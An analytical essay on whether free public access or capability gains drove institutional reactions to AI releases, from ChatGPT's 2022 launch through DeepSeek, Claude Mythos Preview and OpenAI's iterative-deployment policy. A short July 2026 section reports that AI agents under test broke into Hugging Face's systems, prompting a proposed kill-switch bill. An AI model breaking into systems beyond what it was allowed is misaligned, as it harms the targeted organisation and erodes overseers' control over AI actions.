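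Adoption seems the likelier source of much of the change. OpenAI announced a million users within the eleven days, and nobody outside the company could have known that number earlier. In the first version of their paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues cited the "unmatched media attention and user base" as a sign that firms and investors were considering how fast the technology might spread. They also reported that the gap between the groups kept widening for several weeks and exceeded 9 percent by the end of March. Investors could test the chatbot on its first day, while evidence of its spread kept arriving. However, they also needed time to work out what its abilities meant for hundreds of different businesses, and the 2024 version finds no significant difference between the groups immediately after the window.

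If investors were reacting to adoption, calling their response a salience shock is misleading. They may have paid more attention because the number of people who wanted to use a language model had actually changed. Later data suggest that the investors' bet had some basis. Across occupations, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with an 8 percent fall in job advertisements after the launch, and exposed firms became more profitable. Other causes of weak demand for office workers could have produced part of that pattern.

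The share prices therefore support a modified version of the access explanation. Free access could move markets without any new ability, by revealing demand that years of sales to developers had not. Capability still matters, because investors would have learned little from the million users if most had given up after a day.

### Google, the schools and Microsoft

Three reactions came after ChatGPT's launch but before GPT-4's public release on 14 March 2023, so that release cannot have caused them.

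In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Citing a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Teams in research and in Trust and Safety, among others, had new orders to help build AI products before a conference expected in May. The reporters linked the alarm to advertising, which had brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue the previous year, because a person who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertising link. A follow-up story in January, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, also said that a possible new way to search the internet mattered most to Google.

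Google's researchers had invented the method underlying ChatGPT, and Grant and Metz thought that LaMDA, Google's unreleased chatbot, could rival it. But Google could not have known before December that the public would take so readily to a chatbot that made things up. This is strong evidence for public access as the explanation, though it does not rule out surprise at the product's quality. LaMDA was good at conversation but, by John Schulman's account, less useful for practical work, and Google's executives may have noticed the difference only when they used ChatGPT.

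The evidence for Google's reasons is also secondhand, because the article gives the reporters' explanation of the alarm and does not quote one from the memo. The January story attributes the phrase "code red" to Pichai, but he later said that he had not used it himself, though he didn't deny that somebody had (Fortune, 2023). The reassignment of staff matters more than the name for it. OpenAI declared its own code red over Google's Gemini in December 2025. In that memo, Sam Altman promised a stronger reasoning model and admitted that the experience of using ChatGPT needed major improvements (Goldman, 2025), which suggests that a company can lose customers through either a weaker model or a worse user experience.

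New York City's education department acted next, confirming on 3 January 2023, 34 days after the launch, that it had blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* quotes a spokesperson who cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about whether the content was safe and accurate. She added that the tool might give quick and easy answers but did not build critical thinking. Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* reported that Los Angeles and Baltimore also blocked the site.

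None of these reasons mentions a recent advance. One of them, the concern about accuracy, is that the model was not capable enough. "Quick and easy answers" describes what a pupil gets from a free page that needs no skill to use. Chalkbeat reports that teachers also worried about capability, fearing that the chatbot wrote essays good enough to make their assignments obsolete. But a pupil with a Playground account could have got a passable essay months earlier, and no district seems to have blocked the Playground.

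*180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the department lifted the block in May 2023 and by October was planning a policy laboratory to guide its use of AI. GPT-4 had come out two months before the block ended, so if the schools had been responding to the strength of the best available model, they should have become stricter. Most pupils were probably still using the free version, which did not include GPT-4, and this weakens the evidence. Even so, the program was no worse at writing essays in May than when the department blocked it in January. The difference was that staff had had four months to get used to it.

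Microsoft's reaction is harder to interpret. In late January it announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion, after investing $3 billion since 2019. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) presents the deal as part of the rush that followed ChatGPT. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and saw models before the public did. In March it disclosed that the chatbot it had added to its Bing search engine in February was already running on GPT-4. The date of the investment announcement doesn't show whether Microsoft was paying for ChatGPT's popularity, for a stronger model that few outsiders had seen, or for both.

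### Italy's order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out. Anyone who sorted reactions by date alone would put the order down to GPT-4. The text of the order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* (2023), does not mention that model. It begins by noting "numerous media interventions" about how ChatGPT worked, and then lists what the authority found when it checked:

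- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts.
- OpenAI did not verify users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The authority concluded that OpenAI was violating five articles of the European Union's data protection regulation. It ordered the company to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to report what it was doing to comply.

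The opening reference to the media is only a clue to why the authority looked into ChatGPT, since press coverage is not a breach of the law. A data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March explains the timing better than GPT-4 does. It exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati* (2023), an Italian news agency's report on the authority's press release. Liguori and Foco (2023), in a legal summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, name both the vast media coverage and the breach as the background to the investigation. The authority's final decision, Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), also traces the start of the case to press reports about the fault of 20 March.

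The legal findings favour the access explanation even more clearly. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on much of the internet by 2020, and that model also made false statements about people. The objections to data collection and inaccuracy would have applied then, but the authority issued its emergency order only after a free service had exposed the Italian public to these problems. Its concern about children depended on access, because a 10-year-old was unlikely to use a paid channel for developers. A more capable model might even have weakened the objection about inaccuracy by making fewer mistakes.

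Two days after the order, Scudiero (2023) wrote in the newspaper Il Foglio (*La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*) that the authority had in effect adopted the demand, popularly associated with Elon Musk, for a moratorium on generative AI. The order contains nothing about the dangers of stronger models, though the comparison was natural because the two demands arrived in the same week. Commentators who conflated them made a privacy dispute look like part of the alarm over GPT-4.

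### GPT-4 and the fear of extreme risk

A rival account of these months holds that ChatGPT drew the attention of the public and of business, while GPT-4, a real gain in capability, drove the concern that AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. OpenAI at first sold GPT-4 mainly to subscribers and admitted developers from a waiting list. If this account is right, a capability gain can shock institutions even when access is restricted.

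GPT-4's advance was much easier to measure than ChatGPT's, and a friendlier chat interface could not have produced it. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth.

The best evidence for the rival account, that institutions were reacting to a jump in capability, is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published it in late March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. These claims are about what models could do or might soon do, and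 have little to do with free public access.

But the letter's mention of GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it seems. A proposal to limit the strength of models has to name a model, and GPT-4 was the strongest one on sale. The letter also described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and that race had become visible after ChatGPT. The institute had been warning about advanced AI for years before either release, so the question is why so many people signed this letter and why the press gave it so much space.

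Both releases probably contributed to that. Experts who had followed language models for years learned little from ChatGPT and a good deal from GPT-4. People who had first noticed the technology in December saw a much stronger model arrive only 104 days after ChatGPT. They could easily mistake that gap for the pace of progress, although nearly three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. ChatGPT's fame may therefore have made a real advance look faster than it was. If ChatGPT had never existed and OpenAI had sold GPT-4 to developers, the same experts might have written the same letter for a much smaller audience.

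Talk of catastrophe had also reached the business press before GPT-4 was released. At an event for investors on 12 January, Altman said that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", and Bove reported it in Fortune two weeks later. This counts a little against the rival account, since the remark became news while the public knew only ChatGPT. But Altman had already seen GPT-4, and nobody can tell how much he was thinking of it.

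Investors seem to have responded to GPT-4 as well. Eisfeldt and colleagues noticed a second rise in the shares of exposed firms in early March, days before the release, and suggested that investors were anticipating a more capable model. They did not test this as they had tested the first rise, because people had long known that GPT-4 was coming and the news did not arrive on a single day. OpenAI had also just opened ChatGPT's model to developers at a tenth of the earlier price. The second rise could reflect that cheaper access, expectations of GPT-4, or something else in March.

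The US Senate held its first prominent hearing on the new chatbots on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, began by playing a recording of an artificial copy of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Everybody in the room could have tried ChatGPT, so the demonstration fits the access explanation. But Altman, who testified, told the senators that the technology could "go quite wrong" and proposed that the government license the most capable models. By then, ChatGPT had been public for five and a half months and GPT-4 for two, and the senators had read about both. The hearing covered jobs and elections as well as the dangers of future systems, and it can't fairly be attributed to either release.

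## What releases from 2025 and 2026 show about access and capability

If free access was the main cause of the shock in 2022, a model open to everyone should still draw more attention than a stronger, restricted one. DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025 seems to fit this prediction. Claude Mythos Preview does not, because it alarmed the American government in April 2026 even though the public could not use it.

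### DeepSeek and the delayed fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. In December 2024 it released V3, which it said cost $5.576 million to train, not counting earlier research. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which was V3 with further training in reasoning. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the $5.576 million figure with an estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, o1, on tests of mathematics and science, and cost developers about one twenty-seventh as much to use.

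| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes its training cost |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek's free app comes out, running V3 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 24–25 January | The app has more than twice as many daily users as a week earlier |
| 27 January | The app tops Apple's American chart of free apps, and Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent |

Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* gives the app's dates, and Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* gives the growth in users. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value that Monday, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to heise online's *DeepSeek hype*.

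The cost figure had been public for about a month before investors acted on it. This looks like the EntreMed case, in which a front-page story moved a share price months after the scientific publication. But V3's cost did not show that DeepSeek could match o1. That evidence came with R1, a week before the market reacted, and a week is a short time for analysts to check a technical claim. Taboga uses commentary from the time to date the reaction, which he places after the first data on the app's spread and the first outside analyses. He does not try to separate the effect of the release from that of other news, such as company earnings.

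The app's popularity was also an odd reason to sell Nvidia shares, since more users need more chips. According to Taboga, investors were worried by the claim that companies could train and run good models with far fewer chips than expected. The app may have made that claim widely known. It may also have persuaded investors that the cheap model was good enough for people to choose it over expensive ones. That would have been new information about demand, as ChatGPT's million users had been.

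Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, thought the public had noticed the wrong release. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called V3 "the real innovation" and R1 much less interesting as engineering. He also denied that V3 was unusually cheap. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, and V3 was weaker than the best American models by a margin equivalent to roughly a factor of two in training cost. A model that cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier would therefore have been on trend. If he is right, the underlying facts had changed little and the reaction was a salience shock. However, Amodei had an interest in making this argument, because he was defending both his company's spending and the American restrictions on selling chips to China.

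Later sales partly support him. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, so cheaper models had not reduced the demand for chips. The investors' mistake was understandable, since they could not know how much more people would use AI once it cost less.

Free access alone does not explain why DeepSeek drew so much attention. By 24 January, its app had been free for two weeks, with a model close to the best, but ranked only 133rd among free apps on Google Play. In a footnote, Amodei guessed that R1 drew so much attention because it showed users its reasoning as it worked, whereas o1 showed only the final answer. He called this "a user interface choice" that had nothing to do with the model itself. OpenAI's staff gave a similar explanation for ChatGPT.

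Researchers later tried to work out how the attention spread. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, collected posts from 17 communities on Bluesky, a social network, between January 2025 and August 2026. Of the five model families they followed, DeepSeek had the highest peak, after which mentions fell to a low, flat level. The researchers modelled each person who had not yet posted about DeepSeek as starting to do so at the rate

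β × e(t) + μ(t),

where e(t) is the number of accounts the person follows that are currently discussing it, β is the influence of each such account, and μ(t) is the influence of everything else. The groups with a strong direct response to the event were not always those in which the topic spread strongly from member to member. A single count of posts hides this difference. Unfortunately, μ(t) treats someone who tried the app in the same way as someone who read about Nvidia's losses, so the model cannot separate the effect of access from that of news coverage. The communities also consisted mostly of academics and people with a particular interest in AI.

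### A faster reaction to Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. On a widely used index of model quality it ranked third, close behind the best American models. Moonshot charged about half as much per token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models ahead of it. But K3 used a lot of tokens, so running all the index's tests on it cost only 29 percent less, a far smaller discount than R1's. This time investors did not wait for data on users. Taboga compares the changes in share prices, in percent:

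| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 (mainly technology companies) | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no figure | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no figure | −35.1 |

The heaviest losses in 2026 fell on other Chinese developers, whose main product was a model that K3 could replace. Large Chinese companies with many other businesses, such as Alibaba and Tencent, lost about 1 percent. This suggests that investors were responding to a capable new competitor rather than a sudden drop in the cost of AI. War news and a wider fall in chip shares also affected the market during the same three days, so nobody can say how much of the loss K3 caused.

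The difference in speed helps the access explanation. In January 2025, the reaction came after a free app had spread. By July 2026, investors had learned to watch for Chinese models and reacted to the announcement alone. An audience that is already paying attention apparently needs less proof that other people care. ChatGPT had similarly prepared the public to take an intense interest in GPT-4.

### OpenAI's image generator

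OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. On OpenAI's podcast, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, described the response as "another mini ChatGPT moment". He said 5 percent of India's internet users had tried the generator over a single weekend. That would be about 45 million of India's roughly 900 million internet users, although Turley was speaking from memory and about his own product.

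OpenAI had let the public make pictures with DALL·E 2 since 2022, and later with DALL·E 3, although this case is often put beside ChatGPT as an example of what easy access can do. According to Mark Chen, the change was that the new model often produced the right picture at the first attempt, so users no longer had to pick the best from a grid. It was also better at "variable binding", which means attaching each described property to the right object. A model that is weak at this may draw a blue cube on a red ball when asked for a red cube on a blue ball. Users could also supply a photograph and ask for it in another style, and many began by turning themselves into anime characters.

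These are gains in capability as well as usability, because skilled prompting cannot make an unreliable model reliable. Turley credited a "discontinuity", a point at which something suddenly works as people expect. The image generator therefore mostly supports the rival view from 2022, that a modest improvement can carry a model past a threshold. Free access then determined how many people could respond to that improvement. But Turley was describing delight among users, and a surge in use on this scale need not alarm any institution.

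### Reasoning models and the free release of GPT-5

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which greatly raises its scores on such problems. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. For nearly a year afterwards, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to choose it from a menu of confusingly named models.

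On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model for all users, including those who paid nothing. As OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) explains, a program called a router judged each question and sent the harder ones to a reasoning model. Three days later Altman published figures on how many people used reasoning on a given day:

| Users | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | under 1 percent | 7 percent |
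| Plus subscribers | 7 percent | 24 percent |

Willison (2025) read the first column as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu to get a better model. Neither price nor permission kept subscribers from using reasoning models, since they had already paid for them and could select one with a click or two. Yet on an ordinary day 93 percent of subscribers did not use one. Their use more than tripled when the software chose the model for them, although the subscription stayed the same.

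The figures are provisional because Altman gave them while use was still rising, and he said he expected it to grow further, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025). OpenAI had warned that free users might wait a few days for full reasoning, which would make 7 percent too low, though curiosity about a new product could have made it too high.

ChatGPT's largest spike in the Bluesky data came at GPT-5's launch, but "gpt-5" was one of the search terms for ChatGPT, so posts that merely named the new model added to the count. Much of the talk among regular users was also unfavourable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes their anger at being routed automatically and their complaints about a "lobotomized" chatbot with less personality. Such posts don't suggest that free users had just discovered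 what reasoning models could do.

The comparison therefore only partly supports the access explanation. Millions of people used a stronger kind of model because OpenAI had made it free and automatic, and public interest rose that week. But no wave of emergency measures followed, as it had in the winter of 2022. By the time of this release, schools and companies had been dealing with ChatGPT for more than two and a half years, and they did not have to make new decisions because a chatbot had become better at mathematics.

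OpenAI partly reversed the change in December 2025. Free users and those on the cheap Go plan again received the faster model unless they selected reasoning. Gizmodo emphasised the cost savings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* pointed out that reasoning can take minutes and that most users do not want to wait. OpenAI does not seem to have published the share of free users who still chose reasoning after the reversal, which would show how much of the rise to 7 percent depended on the router.

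### The gap between free and frontier systems

By the end of October 2026, the models available in ChatGPT differed widely by plan. Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, even when they asked for more thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Eligible paying subscribers got GPT-6. In ordinary chat, OpenAI offered its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, only to business customers and subscribers on its most expensive personal plans.

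People who know only the free version may naturally underestimate what AI can do. *You're using ChatGPT all wrong*, a 2025 Fast Company column, made a similar argument, noting that providers tend to offer the quicker, weaker version first and that users could not easily tell which one had answered them. Altman's figures make the idea more plausible, since hardly any free users would have used a reasoning model on a given day in early August 2025.

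None of this measures what people believe. A test of that would ask free and paying users to predict how the best current models will do on a set of tasks, then compare their predictions with the results. It would also have to give some people paid access at random, because those who choose to pay probably follow AI more closely. Someone who uses a weak free model but watches alarming reports on television may overestimate the strong models rather than underestimate them.

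### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but did not put it on sale. The model was generally strong, but the worry was its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so without a commercial release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave early access to organisations including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that defenders would have a head start.

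On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the risks of a new Anthropic model. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) described the meeting, citing anonymous sources. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). By 10 April, the breakfast television show Good Morning America had covered the story in *New Anthropic model raising alarm for cyberattacks* (2026).

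The meeting was perhaps a little less dramatic than "summons" suggests, because many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. The reaction continued with a letter to Bessent dated 3 June, available on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), that used Mythos to argue against his cuts to bank supervision. The government later restricted a successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic took that model offline and restored it to some American organisations only after officials approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By July journalists were asking how the government decided which models were safe to release, as in an article described in CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026). Judged by what officials did, this response was bigger than New York's block on a website.

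Public access alone cannot explain the bankers' reaction, because no large group of users had shown what the model could do. The bankers were reacting to a reported capability, and most of them had heard about it from Anthropic and the Treasury. Some had more information, since JPMorganChase was a launch partner.

The stakes help to explain why a report was enough. Suppose an institution acts when

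p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the new model will lead to harm, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of precautions. A bank that could lose $2 billion in an attack, and can reduce the risk for $20 million, should act once it thinks the danger has risen by a single percentage point. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the precautions work.) A warning from the Treasury could easily persuade it of that. A school loses little from one dishonest essay, so it needs good reason to think that many pupils will cheat, and in 2022 only a free and popular product supplied one.

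The two cases also differ in whose access matters. A chatbot can change a pupil's homework only if the pupil can use it, but a bank is exposed to any attacker who has the right tool, whether or not the bank or the public can use it. Future access still mattered. Bessent and Powell warned of Mythos "and potential similar models", according to Bloomberg Government, and the fear was that criminals would soon have one.

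Restricting access may have strengthened the alarm, because a company that declines to sell its best model gives up revenue, which makes its warning easier to believe than an advertisement. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, but the argument stayed mostly among researchers. By 2026, Anthropic had a more dangerous capability to report and an audience that had been hearing about AI since ChatGPT. Nobody can test how much each contributed. Withholding the model was also only part of the event. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that five bank chiefs were in the room. Each could see that the others had heard the warning, which created common knowledge on a small scale and in an official setting, as ChatGPT's users had done in public.

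### The agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 it became known that AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public could learn about the break-in without using the agents.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, soon introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Zvi explains in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as an example, but he also said two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had insufficient guardrails, so the bill was a response to more than the break-in. Another bill introduced around the same time, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules on safety plans and incident reports. Its core came from existing state laws, and it is harder to trace to any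 one event.

Other legislators seem to have been less interested. Altman was visiting Congress around then to preview a new model, and when reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up, he answered "not really". He had reason to play the matter down, but Zvi, who follows the subject closely, also found it odd that Altman had faced so few questions about the attack. The early evidence shows that an incident can prompt specific proposals without public access or mass use. But introducing a bill takes only a few people, while passing one takes hundreds, so the proposals do not show that this incident shocked institutions as widely as ChatGPT did.

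### Releases that drew little attention

All these cases are memorable, which is a reason to distrust them as evidence. Anyone who collects only famous releases will find features they share, but cannot tell whether forgotten releases shared them too. Suppose four out of 100 releases caused a shock, and three of those four were free. If 40 of the 100 were free, then 7.5 percent of the free releases caused a shock, against 1.7 percent of the restricted ones, and free access looks important. If 90 were free, the same four cases give 3.3 percent for free releases and 10 percent for restricted ones, and restriction looks important.

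A fair test would start from a list of releases chosen without regard to how much attention they received. The Bluesky study comes closer than most because it followed five model families over 19 months, but the researchers still picked seven events to mark on the graph. They chose R1 for detailed study because it had set off a pronounced burst.

Even so, Gemini 3, a major new model from Google, produced only a modest and short-lived rise in mentions in the study's data. Mentions of Claude climbed in early 2026 before either of the Claude events in the study, and then stayed high. Attention can evidently build without a launch, a scandal or any other single event to explain it.

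DeepSeek's V3 was a large advance for an openly available model. Amodei and his colleagues noticed it at once, but the wider world mostly ignored it in December 2024. The free app that gave people access to V3 was a modest success at best in its first two weeks. Neither the gain in capability nor free access to it drew much attention until both became famous with R1.

### What claim fits the cases

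The 2022 explanation still holds in a narrower form. Free access to a capable, easy-to-use model is one way AI comes to institutions' attention. Official warnings, as with Mythos, and incidents are others. Market losses can also draw attention, though Nvidia's fall was itself a reaction that then became news other people reacted to.

Each of these routes gives an institution reason to think that a model will affect its own decisions, and often lets it see that others think so too. Mass use did this for schools in 2022 because they could see their pupils using ChatGPT. Mass use was much less necessary for banks in 2026, because the Treasury had warned them and they had far more to lose.

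A claim that allows several routes to a reaction can become too easy to satisfy, because someone can usually find a warning or an incident after the fact. It needs cases that would count against it. The claim would be wrong if institutions reacted strongly to a new model that few people could use, with no official warning, incident or market loss beforehand, because capability alone would then have been enough. It would also count against the claim if a free model spread to tens of millions of people and clearly affected what schools or companies had to decide, but they still didn't react. On Turley's evidence, the image generator is not such a case, because most institutions had nothing to decide about people making cartoon pictures of themselves.

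## What this means for releasing AI in small steps

OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a modest step in a long series of releases, but it still shocked institutions. This raises doubts about the company's policy of iterative deployment, or releasing AI in small steps. How serious those doubts are depends on what the small steps are meant to achieve, and OpenAI has stated more than one goal.

### What OpenAI expects small steps to do

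OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, when schools and competitors were still reacting to ChatGPT. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one, because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They could also work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get something right. *Our approach to AI safety*, which OpenAI also published in 2023, added that firsthand experience of the tools had helped bring people into the debate.

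According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the purposes of iterative deployment are to learn about safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". He now considers OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2 in full misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

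OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Unlike iterative deployment, which governs releases, such limits would govern what developers build.

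OpenAI's case for small steps contains three separate claims:

- **Prevention:** small steps in capability spare society sudden shocks.
- **Early warning:** shocks will come, but small steps bring them forward to a time when systems are weak and mistakes are cheap.
- **Safety feedback:** developers learn from real use how their systems fail and how people misuse them.

ChatGPT's reception bears only on prevention and early warning. A developer can learn from real use whether or not the launch alarms anybody.

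Small steps can be defended as both prevention and early warning if they are expected to produce several mild surprises instead of one severe one. But anyone who switches between the two defenses can make every outcome look like a success, because a calm launch shows that the steps were small enough and an alarming one shows that the warning came in time. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called ChatGPT's release "a Rorschach test". Those who expected AI to advance in sudden jumps saw the release as harmful, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. That describes the disagreement fairly, but it doesn't specify what reception would have counted as evidence against releasing AI in small steps.

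### Altman's difficulty with the prevention claim

Sam Altman has acknowledged that releasing AI in small steps did not prevent shock in the way he had expected. In January 2023, he pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost three years earlier. He said the step from there to ChatGPT "should have been predictable" and that he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated" about it (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*).

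In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, Fridman asked whether more leaps like ChatGPT were coming. Altman replied that to him "it all feels pretty continuous". He said that AI and surprise don't go together, and that OpenAI's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world". But people like Fridman kept telling him that they saw leaps, so he concluded that the company was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release "even more iteratively". He still didn't know what that would mean in practice. Fridman suggested version numbers such as 4.71 and 4.72.

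ChatGPT's history suggests that public surprise depends on whether people can use a model for free, rather than on how much it improves on the previous one. Releasing models in smaller steps may therefore do little to prevent that surprise.

### A simple measure of surprise

Suppose that people revise their idea of what AI can do only when a model reaches a mass audience. Then

surprise = capability of the current model − capability at the last mass release.

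A developer who follows every model subtracts the capability of the *previous model* instead, and usually gets a much smaller number. In this invented example, four models have capabilities of 10, 14, 18 and 20, and only the first and last reach the public:

| Model | Capability | Who can use it | Step from the previous model | Public surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Everybody | – | – |
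| Second | 14 | Developers | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 18 | Developers | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20 | Everybody | 2 | 10 |

The public's surprise is the sum of all the steps since the last mass release, 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. That is five times the size of the final step, which is the smallest of the three. If the developer had covered the same distance in ten steps of 1, the public would still have been surprised by 10. Opening one of the models in between would have helped. If the second model had been open to everybody, the public would have had a surprise of 4 and later one of 6.

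A plausible explanation for Altman's misjudgment is that he was comparing ChatGPT with models that OpenAI's customers had been using for months, while most other people were comparing it with the last chatbot they had tried, if any. People had also learned little from the language models already built into other products. Google had been using advances in language understanding to improve its search results, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, but someone who gets better search results learns very little about what a language model can do.

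The formula is crude. No single number can describe a model that is good at essays and bad at arithmetic. "Capability" also has to mean what an ordinary user gets out of a model, which includes usability. The dialogue training that OpenAI added in 2022 therefore counts as part of the jump. Surprise also does not always become a shock. Free users got a large and sudden improvement when GPT-5 brought them reasoning models in 2025, but few institutions had anything new to decide.

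### When news does part of the work

People also learn about models they can't use, from newspapers, colleagues and official warnings. Suppose that each report about a restricted model moves the public's estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (reported capability − old estimate).

Here λ (lambda) is the share of the gap that a report closes. It is 0 if people ignore the news and 1 if they believe it completely. For the same four models, the results are:

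| λ | Estimate after the second model | Estimate after the third | Surprise at the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 12.75 | 7.25 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 14 | 18 | 2 |

OpenAI's staff live in the bottom row. A headteacher in 2022 was probably near the top one.

Once λ is above zero, the size of the steps matters again. Suppose a developer keeps releasing restricted models, each better than the last by an amount d. Each report closes a share λ of the gap s, and each new model adds d, so the gap stops growing when s = (1 − λ)s + d, which gives s = d / λ. If each report closes half the gap, a mass release will never surprise the public by more than two steps. If each closes a tenth, the limit is ten steps.

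So Altman's idea of releasing more iteratively could work if people give each small release as much attention as they would have given a large one. But they may give it less. A newspaper that puts GPT-5 on its front page might not cover version 4.71 at all, and if halving the size of each step also halves λ, the limit doesn't change.

Bond investors seem to respond to the size of an AI advance, not only to how many people can use it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines yields on American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that participants in a crowdsourced forecast treated as good news about the pace of AI progress. This pattern is hard to explain if investors respond only to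 the number of users. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many of these releases also gave the public a new product on the same day.

News can also make people overestimate a model. In the January 2023 interview, Altman complained about rumours of GPT-4, then unreleased, and said that people were "begging to be disappointed" because they seemed to expect an actual AGI. In the formula, overestimation corresponds to a λ above 1. With a λ of 1.5, a report about the second model would raise the public's estimate from 10 to 16, above the model's capability of 14. Access would then lower the estimate.

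### Early warning, and the race it started

Even if small steps did not prevent the shock of 2022, they may have brought it at a good time. Altman argued in the same interview that it was better to put out "a very weak and imperfect system" and improve it gradually than to launch the kind of system the whole industry would have in a few years. He added that Covid had shown society could adapt to massive changes faster than he had expected.

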